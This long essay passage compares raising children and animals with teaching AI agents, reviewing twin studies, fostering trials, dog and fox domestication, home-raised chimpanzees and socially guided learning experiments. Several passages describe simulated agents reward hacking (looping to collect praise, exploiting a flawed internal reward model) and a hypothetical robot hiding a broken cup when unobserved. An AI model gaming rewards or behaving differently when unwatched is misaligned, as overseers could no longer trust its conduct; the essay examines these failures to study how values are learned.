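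But a small shared-environment effect means only that the homes in the sample differed too little, or in the wrong ways, to produce large differences in kindness. Suppose every family in a town responded to lying in the same way. The children would still differ in how much they lied, but their parents' response couldn't explain any of the differences because it didn't vary. Heritability might be very high, yet children with the same genes could lie far more in a neighbouring town that rewarded lying. Viding and Pingault make this point using the reaction norm, the range of outcomes that one set of genes can produce in different environments. Twin studies include few homes that resemble a Bucharest institution, and none that resemble the environment a company might design for raising a robot.

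A human heritability figure of 60 per cent can't be read as the share of an AI's values that its makers have to build in, because heritability depends on how much the individuals being compared differ in endowment and upbringing. If a manufacturer sells ten thousand identical copies of the tidying robot and the families raise them differently, heritability is zero because the copies have the same endowment, even if their common program determines almost everything they do. Heritability is close to 100 per cent if the manufacturer instead puts ten different programs through identical training, even if none of them would be safe without it.

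### Coaching the parents

Studies of parenting programs are more relevant to a developer because they measure how children change when their upbringing is deliberately changed. Smith and colleagues (2019) studied a program that coached parents in encouraging good behaviour, setting limits and building family relationships. The children were less irritable at four, and lower irritability predicted fewer behavioural and emotional problems at ten and a half. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that foster care in Bucharest also reduced irritability at 16, more than a decade after the formal trial had ended.

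The American program Fast Track was far more intensive. Its researchers chose 891 kindergarten children who were already aggressive at home and at school, and assigned about half of them to ten years of help, including training for their parents, lessons in social skills and tutoring. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2015 that at age 25, 59 per cent of the group that got help had some psychiatric or substance problem, against 69 per cent of the others. The group that got help also had fewer convictions for violent and drug crimes. The program therefore prevented psychiatric or substance problems in about one child in ten, a worthwhile benefit but a modest one for anyone who hopes that good teaching will reliably produce good agents. Nobody can say which part of the program was responsible.

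The review of children in alternative care describes six weeks of compassion training, meant to develop empathy, for foster children with an average age of nearly 15. Afterwards they were no less callous than children still on the waiting list. The comparison with Fast Track fits the view of Minai, and of Aydin and colleagues, that values should come early, but it fits equally well with the view that values take a long time to develop, since Fast Track lasted ten years.

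In the Bucharest data, children who entered foster care earlier did better at first, but by adolescence their advantage had mostly faded. Staying with the same foster family was barely associated with outcomes in early childhood but clearly associated with them in adolescence, when the children who had stayed had fewer psychiatric symptoms (by 0.25 standard deviations). Neither age of entry nor staying with one family was randomly assigned, and difficult children may be more likely to lose their placements. All the fostered children had also found families before they turned three, so the data don't cover much later starts. Still, designers of an agent's upbringing should probably worry as much about its later years as about how early its lessons begin.

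### Helpful toddlers and indifferent babies

Helpfulness would look more innate if children helped people before anyone taught them to. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested this in 2006 with 24 children aged 18 months. An adult dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his hands full, like the father at the closet door in Stefik and Price's example. In the control versions, he threw the marker down on purpose or wasn't trying to open the cabinet. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, usually within seconds, before the adult asked, and without praise or a reward. They helped more when he needed it than in the control versions, so they weren't just fetching things for fun.

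To help someone, a child has to recognise what that person is trying to do and want to assist. Both appear early and look spontaneous. But 18-month-olds have already lived with people who hand over toys and say thank you, so the experiment can't rule out that the children learned to help at home.

Younger babies would provide better evidence, and for some years they seemed to. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet-like shape with eyes as it struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either character, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as a sign that humans are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

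The result has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. Then 37 laboratories on five continents ran it together in the ManyBabies 4 project. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that they tested 1,018 infants and could use the data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw a struggling climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. When a lifeless object replaced the climber, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

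A weaker version of the claim may still be true. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that infants looked more at a helper in a scene with a ball instead of a hill. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball scene may work better than the hill scene. The same infants had difficulty with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. If the preference is real, it is either small or appears later in the first year than Hamlin's experiment suggested, so learning has more time to influence it.

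This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a machine, because if people don't need an inborn ability to tell good characters from bad ones, as may be the case, an engineer might be able to leave it out. The toddlers' eagerness to help is harder to leave out, because nobody has shown where it comes from. Experience could produce it only in a child who already finds other people interesting, and that interest may be inherited. People can test this by raising an animal that lacks that interest.

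### Wolf puppies in human beds

Dogs descend from wolves but have lived with people for thousands of years. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolf puppies' upbringing gave them the advantage of more human contact. People fed them by hand from soon after birth, stayed with them nearly around the clock and slept next to them, while the dog puppies mostly lived with their mothers and littermates.

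Although the wolf puppies had more human company, the dog puppies were much keener to approach people and made more eye contact. In one test, a person hid food under one of two bowls and pointed to it. Seventeen of 31 dog puppies did better than guessing, while none of 26 wolf puppies did. The two grods did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control that didn't involve people, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the result. Something innate made the dogs attend to people, and the wolves' extra human company didn't make up for its absence.

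The dogs came from a program that breeds assistance animals, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap between wolves and dogs in general. This hardly weakens the point about inherited traits, since breeding also changes them.

Other experiments suggest a larger role for upbringing. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* compared hand-reared wolves with dogs at several ages. At eight weeks, the wolves struggled and bit their handlers more, but those willing to take part followed a simple pointing gesture as well as the dogs did. At four months, they did markedly worse than dogs when the gesture was briefer and made from farther away. Adult wolves that had lived closely with people followed this harder gesture about as well as dogs, and were more willing to cooperate than young wolves. On this evidence, wolves' inherited traits made learning from people slower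 and more difficult, but not impossible.

Dogs may also owe less of their cooperativeness to domestication than people assume. In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, Range and Virányi (2015) point out that most comparisons of dogs and wolves look only at how the animals treat people, so they may show only that dogs accept humans as partners more easily. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, which raises both species the same way, wolves were highly cooperative with one another. Range and Virányi think dogs inherited this ability from the ancestors they share with wolves. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* then tested each species with a human partner. Both succeeded, but the wolves tended to take the initiative, while the dogs waited to see what the person would do.

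That last difference matters for AI development. A wolf-like robot and a dog-like robot might tidy a room equally well with a family's help, so a test that scored only the room's tidiness would not distinguish them. But only the dog-like robot would stop when someone hesitated. Training that rewards successful cooperation does not necessarily produce deference, and most people who talk about aligned AI want at least some of both.

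### Foxes bred to be tame

The wolf experiments hold upbringing roughly constant and compare inherited traits that evolution has already produced. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to produce new ones through selective breeding. *Being a Dog* describes how he tested silver foxes from fur farms for friendliness towards people and bred the friendliest. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the foxes were wagging their tails, and some had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, though nobody had selected for these traits. Researchers later bred wild-caught rats in the same way and again got tamer animals with other changes in behaviour and body chemistry.

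Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, explained in 1999 that the team deliberately kept most of the foxes in cages and gave them only brief, timed contact with people, so that any tameness would come from breeding rather than teaching. The researchers let no more than about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females reproduce. They also gave newborn pups to foster mothers from other lines and moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. From such tests, Trut estimated that genes explained about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to people. Even if most of the variation had other causes, selection on the genetic part was enough to change the population.

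Critics have since pointed out that Belyaev's foxes did not start out wild. *Fear and Foxes* recounts how historical research and DNA traced their ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where owners wanted foxes that had beautiful fur and would breed in captivity. By one account, farmers had favoured docile animals for more than fifty generations before Belyaev chose his first pair. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of unselected farm foxes differed more from those of wild foxes than from those of Belyaev's tame ones. The samples were small, but the result supports the argument of Lord and colleagues that much of the change came before 1959. *The taming of the neural crest* adds that most domesticated species have only some of the traits that supposedly come with tameness.

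The criticism mainly weakens the claim that breeding for tameness reliably produces floppy ears and the other associated traits. The evidence for tameness itself is much less affected, because Belyaev's foxes were far friendlier than farm foxes with the same ancestors. The criticism also changes what AI developers should learn from how quickly he succeeded. He began with foxes that could already tolerate people because of fur farmers' earlier breeding, so his speed doesn't show how long it would take to start from wild foxes. An engineer who breeds variants of a language model has a similar head start, because the model has already absorbed a great deal of human behaviour. An engineer who begins with random connection strengths would first have to produce the equivalent of the foxes' initial tolerance.

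The fox experiment therefore gives good support to Boudry and Friederich's argument that breeders get what they select for, and upbringing contributed little to the result. But tameness is easier to select for than honesty when nobody is watching, because it shows within minutes and a fox can't fake it. A tame fox also doesn't necessarily behave well in other ways. Belyaev measured how foxes behaved towards people who approached them, which doesn't show how they would treat other animals, such as chickens.

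### Apes in human homes

Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, and several families have tried raising one like a child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee of seven and a half months, and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. They treated the two as similarly as they could, including in how they dressed and fed them. At first Gua was better than Donald at obeying spoken requests, and she learned to kiss her guardians after misbehaving. She never learned to talk, though Donald began to copy her food bark. Around 1950 Keith and Catherine Hayes spent years teaching another home-raised chimpanzee, Viki, to speak, but she learned only about four words and could not say any of them clearly.

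Speech may be an unfair test because it depends partly on vocal anatomy, so helping is a better one. Warneken and Tomasello also gave some of their tasks to three young chimpanzees that people had raised. The chimpanzees fetched things that the adult couldn't reach, but did not reliably help with the other problems, such as the cabinet, possibly because they didn't understand what the adult was trying to do. So a willingness to help people isn't unique to humans, but we can't tell from three animals how much of it came from living with people.

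Travis, a chimpanzee raised in a Connecticut home from infancy, dressed himself and ate at the table. In 2009, aged 13, he mauled his owner's friend, whom he had known for years. One attack proves little about chimpanzees in general, and well-raised people have committed worse crimes. But his owner had seen more than a decade of reassuring good manners only in situations where Travis was calm. Ten good years with a tidying robot would offer a family similarly limited reassurance if they had never seen its usual routine disrupted.

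The families who raised apes could change their teaching but not the animal. If a chimpanzee ignored a lesson, the Hayeses could only try another lesson or be more patient. A robot's makers could change the robot's attention and reward systems, then repeat the same lesson. So the failure of a human upbringing to turn a chimpanzee into a person is a better argument against taking whatever machine is available and relying on a loving upbringing alone than against the possibility of ever raising a machine well.

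A robot's endowment can be designed freely, but a newly designed social drive has no track record. People know how dogs behave when hungry, frightened or alone because they have lived with them for thousands of years. A new drive might work well with the first thousand families and badly with the next, or make the robot so keen on human company that it learns a burglar's wishes as readily as its owner's.

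Engineers could run experiments that would be impossible or unethical with children. They could build two versions of the robot that differ only in whether other people's distress counts as bad for the robot, and make many copies of each. Half the copies of each version would go to families who explain and respond, and half to a program that gives only scores. If good conduct appeared mainly in copies that had both the drive and a family, the drive and the family would be interacting as Hyde and colleagues think genes and praise do. If both versions behaved the same with families as with the program, the families' effort would have been wasted.

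## Robots and simulated agents taught by people

A skill is something an agent can do, while its values show in what it does when it has a choice. The tidying robot needs skill to carry a cup across the room. If it drops the cup, whether it leaves the pieces where someone will find them depends on its values. Researchers have taught machines through social interaction since the late 1990s, but nearly all of the main experiments measured skills. A small simulation in which one agent moves a boulder out of another's way came closest to measuring values.

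The experiments on skills still matter for alignment, because a machine that misreads its teacher can learn bad values from a good one.

### Robots that show what they need

A tutor who scaffolds has to judge what the learner can do, and the learner can make that easier or harder. *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* (Breazeal, 2009) describes robots that Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab designed to make it easier. Kismet, a robot head from the late 1990s, responded to people somewhat as a baby does. It used its expressions to keep play from becoming too intense for it to follow. People also used its gaze and eyebrows as cues to slow their side of a "conversation" to suit it.

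A later robot, Leonardo, learned from the way its teachers moved blocks. Breazeal's group first watched 36 pairs of people build figures out of coloured blocks without talking. The learner in each pair knew which figure to build, and the teacher knew a secret rule, such as using only red and blue blocks. Teachers mostly conveyed the rule by pushing permitted blocks towards the learner and moving the others away. The researchers programmed Leonardo to treat a block's colour or shape as more likely to be allowed when a teacher moved the block closer, and less likely when the teacher moved it away. Eighteen people taught the robot, and it worked out the rule in 33 of 36 sessions.

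Leonardo's software could also take into account what a teacher can see. In one simulated test, a teacher puts a peg in every block she can see, but leaves a blue one empty because a barrier hides it from her. The program correctly concluded that every block should get a peg. When the researchers switched off its model of the teacher's viewpoint, it concluded instead that the rule was to fill every block except the blue one. The tidying robot would need the same ability. If the parents never object to broken pieces under the sofa, it has to work out whether they approve or have never looked there.

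Teaching also limited what Leonardo learned. The group gave the robot a box with buttons, levers and toggles that made it open, play music and change the colour of its lights. Leonardo learned faster and more reliably with a teacher than alone, but it mastered fewer tricks, mainly those the teacher wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar tension between creativity and control in open-ended search. Breazeal wants robots to learn in both ways, and MIT Media Lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* describes learners that take guidance when a teacher is present and follow their own curiosity when the teacher is away.

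### Praise as a message

Turing thought reward carried too little information for teaching. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), people tried to convey more through reward than the learner could use. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. They couldn't give it orders, only send it positive or negative messages with a mouse and click on an object to show what a message was about.

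The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as advice to pick it up. On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's messages were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that some people stopped criticising Sophie because it didn't visibly react.

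Sophie's learning program treated every message as a score and ignored which object the person had clicked. All but one of the participants still taught Sophie the recipe. Breazeal reports that her group later changed the program and the controls to fit what people were trying to communicate, and that the new version learned much more efficiently.

Misreading praise can cause problems besides slow learning. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues point out in *Social is special* (2017) that psychologists have often assumed praise and scolding work through the same learning mechanisms as any other pleasant or unpleasant consequence. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people teach as if this were true. They asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path and into a house without stepping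 on the flowerbeds, and compared two kinds of learner.

One kind treats feedback as something to collect. It chooses the action with the highest value

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here fₜ is the teacher's feedback for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, the maximum is over ways of behaving afterwards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The other kind treats feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. For each behaviour π* that the teacher might have in mind, it calculates

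P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

where h is the history of actions and feedback so far. A behaviour becomes more probable if a teacher who wanted it would have given this feedback. The learner then does what it thinks the teacher most probably wants.

Suppose an owner praises the dog (worth 0.5) for each step towards the house, does nothing when it steps back, and gives it treats (worth 1) for going in, which ends the lesson. The second kind of learner soon learns to go into the house. The first kind, standing at the door with γ = 0.9, can get 1 by going in. If it steps back and forward forever instead, it collects 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.4. So it paces outside the door, in the same sort of loop as the soccer program that vibrated beside the ball.

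Most people teach in a way that creates such loops. In the first experiment, 39 participants judged single steps by a series of dogs, using a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop that would have given a dog collecting rewards a net gain, even according to the participants' own views about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like.

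In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one dog over ten short game days. They taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The teachers didn't reduce their praise for steps along the path, even when a dog exploited it. Every learner could learn the task from simulated teachers who punished backtracking and gave rewards only for reaching the house, but people don't naturally teach that way. They seem to think of punishment as a message too, since *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

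People don't always use praise to mean "that was the right step", though. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way, so a learner needs a good model of how its particular teacher uses praise.

A machine could model its teacher perfectly and still not care what the teacher wants, just as a con artist can read people's approval accurately without caring about them. The communicative dog does what it thinks its owner wants because Ho and colleagues programmed it to. The experiments therefore support building machines that understand what teachers mean, but they don't show what would make those machines care what their teachers want.

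### A caregiver that leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied whether a learner keeps pursuing a taught goal after the teacher has gone. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with a green square and three blocks in random places. It can turn or move forward one square, and each move forward lowers its reward by 0.045. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, which then moves somewhere else. After 6,000 rounds of up to 20 steps each, the caregiver leaves.

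An ordinary reinforcement learner performs almost optimally while the caregiver is there, but soon after the caregiver leaves, it stops reaching the square at all. This makes sense given the agent's rewards. Walking to a square four steps away used to bring a total of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Now the same trip brings −0.18, while standing still brings 0. The researchers could have preserved the agent's good habits by turning off its learning when the caregiver left, but then it couldn't have learned anything else.

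Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second agent an extra neural network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver is away, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

- Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is just the cost of moving.
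- Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver.
- Rᵢ is the internal reward that the extra network predicts.
- P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent.

If the network has learned that reaching the green square is worth 0.4, the trip is again worth 0.22. The agent with this network had internalized the caregiver's standard and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

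The internal model also helped the agent cope with harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one block and then moved them to grids with five. Without a caregiver, agents that could go on learning from their internal reward did better than agents that could no longer learn. They did not differ significantly from agents that still had a caregiver, although with ten runs of each kind the comparison could have missed a small difference. The internal model probably helped because judging a result is easier than achieving it. An agent has to plan a whole sequence of moves to get round five blocks, but the internal model only has to detect when a move has reached the green square.

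This favours teaching a learner what counts as good over drilling it in particular actions. But values often fail to carry over because the new case raises doubt about what is good, as when the tidying robot has to decide whether a half-finished jigsaw is a mess. The harder grids didn't test this, because the five blocks changed only the route to the green square, and reaching it was still good.

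### When the internal model is wrong

An agent that relies on its own model of the caregiver's wishes can fail if that model is wrong. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with an internal model trained on one-twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer goals. It had found loops that its internal model scored highly but that never reached the green square. The agent was reward hacking its own internal model, which is harder to fix than ordinary reward hacking because the caregiver is no longer there to notice.

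Small differences in the amount of teaching may matter a lot. In the main experiment, each doubling of the number of rewards the model was trained on cut its error to about a tenth. If that rate held over the whole range, a model with a twelfth of the data would have nearly 4,000 times the error. The caregiver was also very easy to predict, because it was a program rule that gave a fixed reward for one event. A real family's approval depends on far more, so an internal model of it would probably need much more data.

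Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer a rule for when to end an upbringing. Let B(n) be the benefit of an internal model that has learned from n pieces of feedback, and C(n) the cost of providing them. The learner is ready for independence when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

which means that one more piece of feedback would cost more than the improvement is worth. A company that copied its trained robot would get the benefit with every copy, so by this rule it should teach for much longer than a family would.

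The simulated caregiver saw everything the agent did, but human parents miss some of what a robot does. A robot with a perfectly accurate model of their reactions could therefore still hide the cup. More data wouldn't solve this problem. The robot would need something like Leonardo's model of what the teacher can see.

The formula also treats the caregiver's reward as good from the start, so the agent has a social drive before the caregiver teaches it anything. Byrnes thinks this drive is the hard part. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that learning values requires some innate motivation. Their result shows how a learner that already wants approval could keep a taught goal when it isn't receiving approval. Developers of language models use a similar method when they train a reward model on human ratings.

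### Moving the boulder

The same researchers also tested a version in which the caregiver rewards the learner for helping someone else. A second, green player is trying to reach the green square, but a boulder blocks its way. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the green player reaches the square.

The results matched those of the first experiment. Both kinds of learner began moving the boulder while the caregiver was there. When the caregiver left after 2,400 rounds, the ordinary learner stopped helping, but the one with an internal model kept helping in grids it hadn't seen before. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they do something for others.

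A human parent would probably praise a child as soon as the boulder was out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expect such praise to teach their agent that moving boulders is good in itself, because it can't tell approval of a means from approval of an end. Presumably it would then move boulders that weren't blocking anyone. The researchers avoided this by rewarding only the final result. Parents can't always wait that long, which is another reason for a learner to interpret feedback as Ho and colleagues' communicative dogs do.

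The experiment is weak evidence about values. The helper had no goal of its own, so it never had to choose between its interests and the other player's. The green player was a simple program that walked towards the square whenever it could. The experiment shows that a taught disposition to help can persist without the teacher, at least for a while and in similar situations, but not how strong that disposition is.

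### Scaffolding without a tutor

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver leaves all at once, although their framework allows for one that visits less and less often. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, tried giving a learner more help at first and less later. They built small simulated rooms, modelled on experiments with babies, where an agent has to get help from a scripted character to reach an apple. In the hardest rooms, the agent must make eye contact and say "Help, please" before the character gives hints, such as "Hot" when the agent is next to the right object.

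An agent that trained only in these rooms never mastered them. Two others succeeded after starting with a mixture of rooms, some of which required no eye contact or no words, and moving on to the hardest ones once they were good enough at the mixture. The faster of the two had also practised in rooms where the character fetched the apple and left it for the agent to eat.

This is scaffolding in a weak sense. The help faded, but nobody assessed what the agent could do and adjusted the lesson. A program that orders tasks from easy to hard could do as much. In another experiment, an agent learned the same sequence of eye contact and request without any easier rooms, because Kovač and colleagues gave it a bonus for encountering new words. Rewarding novelty is a standard tool of open-ended search. For this skill, at least, either easier rooms or a novelty bonus was enough.

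The agents generalised poorly to new situations. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to use whatever the character pointed at. It succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time with objects it had practised on, such as boxes and levers. When the character pointed at one of two doors, the success rate fell to 45.2 per cent, about as good as guessing. The agent had learned to open doors, but never with anyone pointing at them.

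Another experiment tested whether an agent that had learned one role in a joint task had also learned something about its partner's role, as children do. The agent showed no sign of this, and in the simplest version it learned the partner's role slightly more slowly than an agent that had practised alone. Kovač and colleagues think it had got used to waiting for its partner.

These small networks were trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about language models, which start with a vast amount of text that includes descriptions of people pointing. They do show how an agent can do well at a social task by learning only which actions are rewarded. A developer who saw the 95.2 per cent figure might wrongly think the agent understood pointing. Similarly, a robot that always apologises after breaking a cup might seem to understand why it should, when it may have learned only that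 apologising is rewarded.

### Learning by following an expert

Social learning transferred much better in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). Its agents, built at Google DeepMind, can watch a person in a simulated three-dimensional world and imitate them, even in settings the agents haven't met before. They learned to do this without any recordings of human behaviour. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of related work, reports that the agents can pick up a new behaviour from a single human demonstration.

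The skill is mostly navigation. The agent sees where an expert goes and can remember it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the project, explains that the agent's connection strengths stay fixed while it does this, so it holds whatever it learns from the person in short-term memory. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, by contrast, changed its connection strengths as it learned, which is why it could lose its good habits when the reward stopped.

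These agents are relevant to a comparison of upbringing with search mainly because they gained their ability to learn from people through an automated process, not from human teachers. The researchers used reinforcement learning in a large range of simulated worlds, which they call an open-ended environment, and adapted the worlds and the agent to each other during training. Much as Turing had suggested, this process found a pupil that people could then teach.

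An agent that learns well from experts is not necessarily a good one. The agents presumably follow experts because doing so increased their reward in training, which gives them no reason to prefer a kind expert to a cruel one. A tidying robot that learned in the same way might follow a burglar as readily as a parent. Children, as Gopnik pointed out, are more selective about whom they learn from.

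### Pupils with goals of their own

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner stood still once nobody rewarded it for moving. Sigaud and colleagues consider this a general weakness of reinforcement learners, most of which would learn nothing without a reward from outside. They propose an autotelic agent, which sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. They want people to influence which goals it chooses, because an agent that ignored human needs would be useless and might be dangerous.

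One early example, IMAGINE, is an agent that explores a simulated playground while a simulated tutor describes the interesting things it does. The agent learns to achieve the outcomes described, then recombines words from the descriptions into goals the tutor hasn't described. For example, an agent that had heard about pushing a ball and lifting a cup could try lifting the ball.

This comes closer to learning values than following a route does, because the tutor influences which goals the agent pursues. But the tutor controls those goals only loosely. If the agent knew a few more words, it could decide to try lifting the cat. Stopping it would then require someone to object and the agent to care about the objection.

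Sigaud and colleagues list 19 properties that make teaching work, based on how children learn, and check which of them existing systems have. The list includes recognising when someone is trying to teach, building a model of the tutor, and internalization. Of the specific agents they rate, only GANGSTR, which trains with a tutoring method called Help Me Explore, gets credit for internalization. None of the 19 properties concerns how an agent treats people, so an agent with all of them could still be very good at learning harmful things, such as how to steal.

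### Testing values in a grid

Kovač and colleagues left morality and fairness for later work. One of their experiments shows that learning a social skill is different from learning a value. They rewarded an agent for eating an apple only if the scripted character wasn't looking, and the agent partly learned to infer what the character could see. The same ability let Leonardo understand a teacher whose view was blocked, and a robot would need it to hide a broken cup.

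Researchers could use the same simulations to measure agents' values with fairly small changes. In the boulder task, they could give the helper its own goal on the other side of the grid and see how much reward it would give up to clear the path after the caregiver had gone. They could also replace the boulder with a locked door. An agent that had learned to care whether the other player got through should look for the key, while one that had learned only to move boulders would have no reason to.

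A test with the apple could resemble the empty house even more closely. A caregiver would teach the agent that the apple belongs to someone else, and would object whenever the agent took it in plain view. The agent would already be able to tell when the caregiver was looking. The caregiver would then turn away, and the researchers would count how often the agent took the apple.

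## What learners take from their teachers

Psychologists already give children something like the apple test. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a version in which an experimenter asks a child of four and a half to guess which stuffed animals are under some scarves. The child can win a prize but must not peek, and may touch things with only one fingertip. The experimenter then leaves the room for three minutes. The child cannot win without cheating, and the researchers record whether the child keeps the rules in each three-second interval.

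A child who keeps to the rules of a game may value fair play, but may also be following a habit or hoping to please the experimenter. A teacher could have passed on any of these motives. A tidying robot that leaves a broken cup in plain view might want the family to know what happened, might be copying what the father does with broken things, or might expect praise for admitting the damage. If it is copying, it will leave sharp pieces out even when there is a toddler in the house. If it wants praise, it will stop leaving them out once hiding them earns more.

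### Copying needless actions

Children copy an adult even when they can see that some of the adult's actions are useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether this depends on liking the adult. Each of 61 children, mostly five-year-olds, first watched one experimenter tear up another's drawing while a third comforted the victim. Then either the kind experimenter or the unkind one used a magnetic rod to take a marble out of a transparent box. Before doing so, the experimenter performed four useless actions: clapping, moving a lever back and forth, tapping the rod three times on one palm, and pressing a button with it.

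The experimenters told each child to get a marble any way they liked, then left the room. The children performed the useless steps as often after watching the unkind experimenter as after the kind one.

Wanting to please an adult can't explain most of this copying. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a similar box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor used it, adding some unnecessary steps. Of the 100 visitors who got the prize out after watching her, 84 copied at least some of those steps. Only 18 of 121 visitors who hadn't seen a demonstration did anything similar. None of them thought anyone was watching, and adults copied about as much as children.

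Children in a German city and in two rural Namibian communities copied more of an adult's actions when the adult was present. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of a decade of research, concludes that such copying varies with the task and the setting and is normally very useful. Children often can't tell why adults do things, so copying everything is a reasonable policy. But it also means that habits spread whatever the teacher's character. A robot that learned this way would pick up the father's pointless habits as readily as his honesty about breakages.

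### Enforcing a made-up rule

People can copy an action without thinking it is right. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether small children treat arbitrary rules as binding by teaching them invented games. In one game, "daxing", the player uses a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

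Three-year-olds often objected, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!" They rarely did so when the experimenter had presented pushing and tilting as equally good. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern but were less likely to talk about how the game should go and more likely to give orders such as "Take the stick!" In a second study, Max used the blocks from a game for ordinary building. Three-year-olds objected much more if he had said he would join the game than if he had said he would build.

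When children protest because a puppet departs from what an adult did, this looks more like holding a value than copying does. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that someone who follows a rule may only want to avoid punishment, whereas an unaffected bystander who enforces it seems to care about how the group does things. Heyes suspects that the bystander does have something to gain, because familiar actions are pleasant to watch, adults have rewarded children for copying, and children have learned that "No!" and "must" make other people change what they are doing. She proposes testing this by rewarding children for doing the opposite of an adult before the experiment. If she is right, they should then protest when the puppet does what the adult did.

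Familiarity alone can't explain the result of the second study, because the children had built with the blocks and played the game, and only Max's announcement differed. Past approval might explain it, if children have learned that people get corrected for saying one thing and doing another. Brandl, Esken and colleagues also argue in *Young children's protest* (2015) that protest is limited evidence of what children understand about norms.

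Children seem to connect conformity with approval very early. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds a group that rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who hadn't. The infants' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. By the age of three, children have had years to learn that rules and approval go together, so an experiment will have trouble separating respect for rules from interest in approval.

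### Borrowed judgments about broken cups

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children to compare two boys. John opens a door without knowing that a tray of cups is behind it, and breaks fifteen of them. Henry breaks one cup while trying to take jam when his mother is out. Children up to about eight tended to think John was naughtier because he did more damage, while older children blamed Henry because of what he was trying to do. Piaget thought children came to care about intentions by cooperating with other children over several years.

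In 1963 Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald tested whether an adult could change how a child makes moral judgments in one sitting. Utech (1971), in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments*, reports that they chose 48 children who judged acts by intentions and 36 who judged them by damage. Each child took turns with a woman in judging new stories, and she always gave the kind of answer the child usually didn't. Both groups moved towards her view and kept to it afterwards, in another room with a different experimenter. Praising the children for changing their answers added nothing to the effect of her example, and praise without an example had no significant effect.

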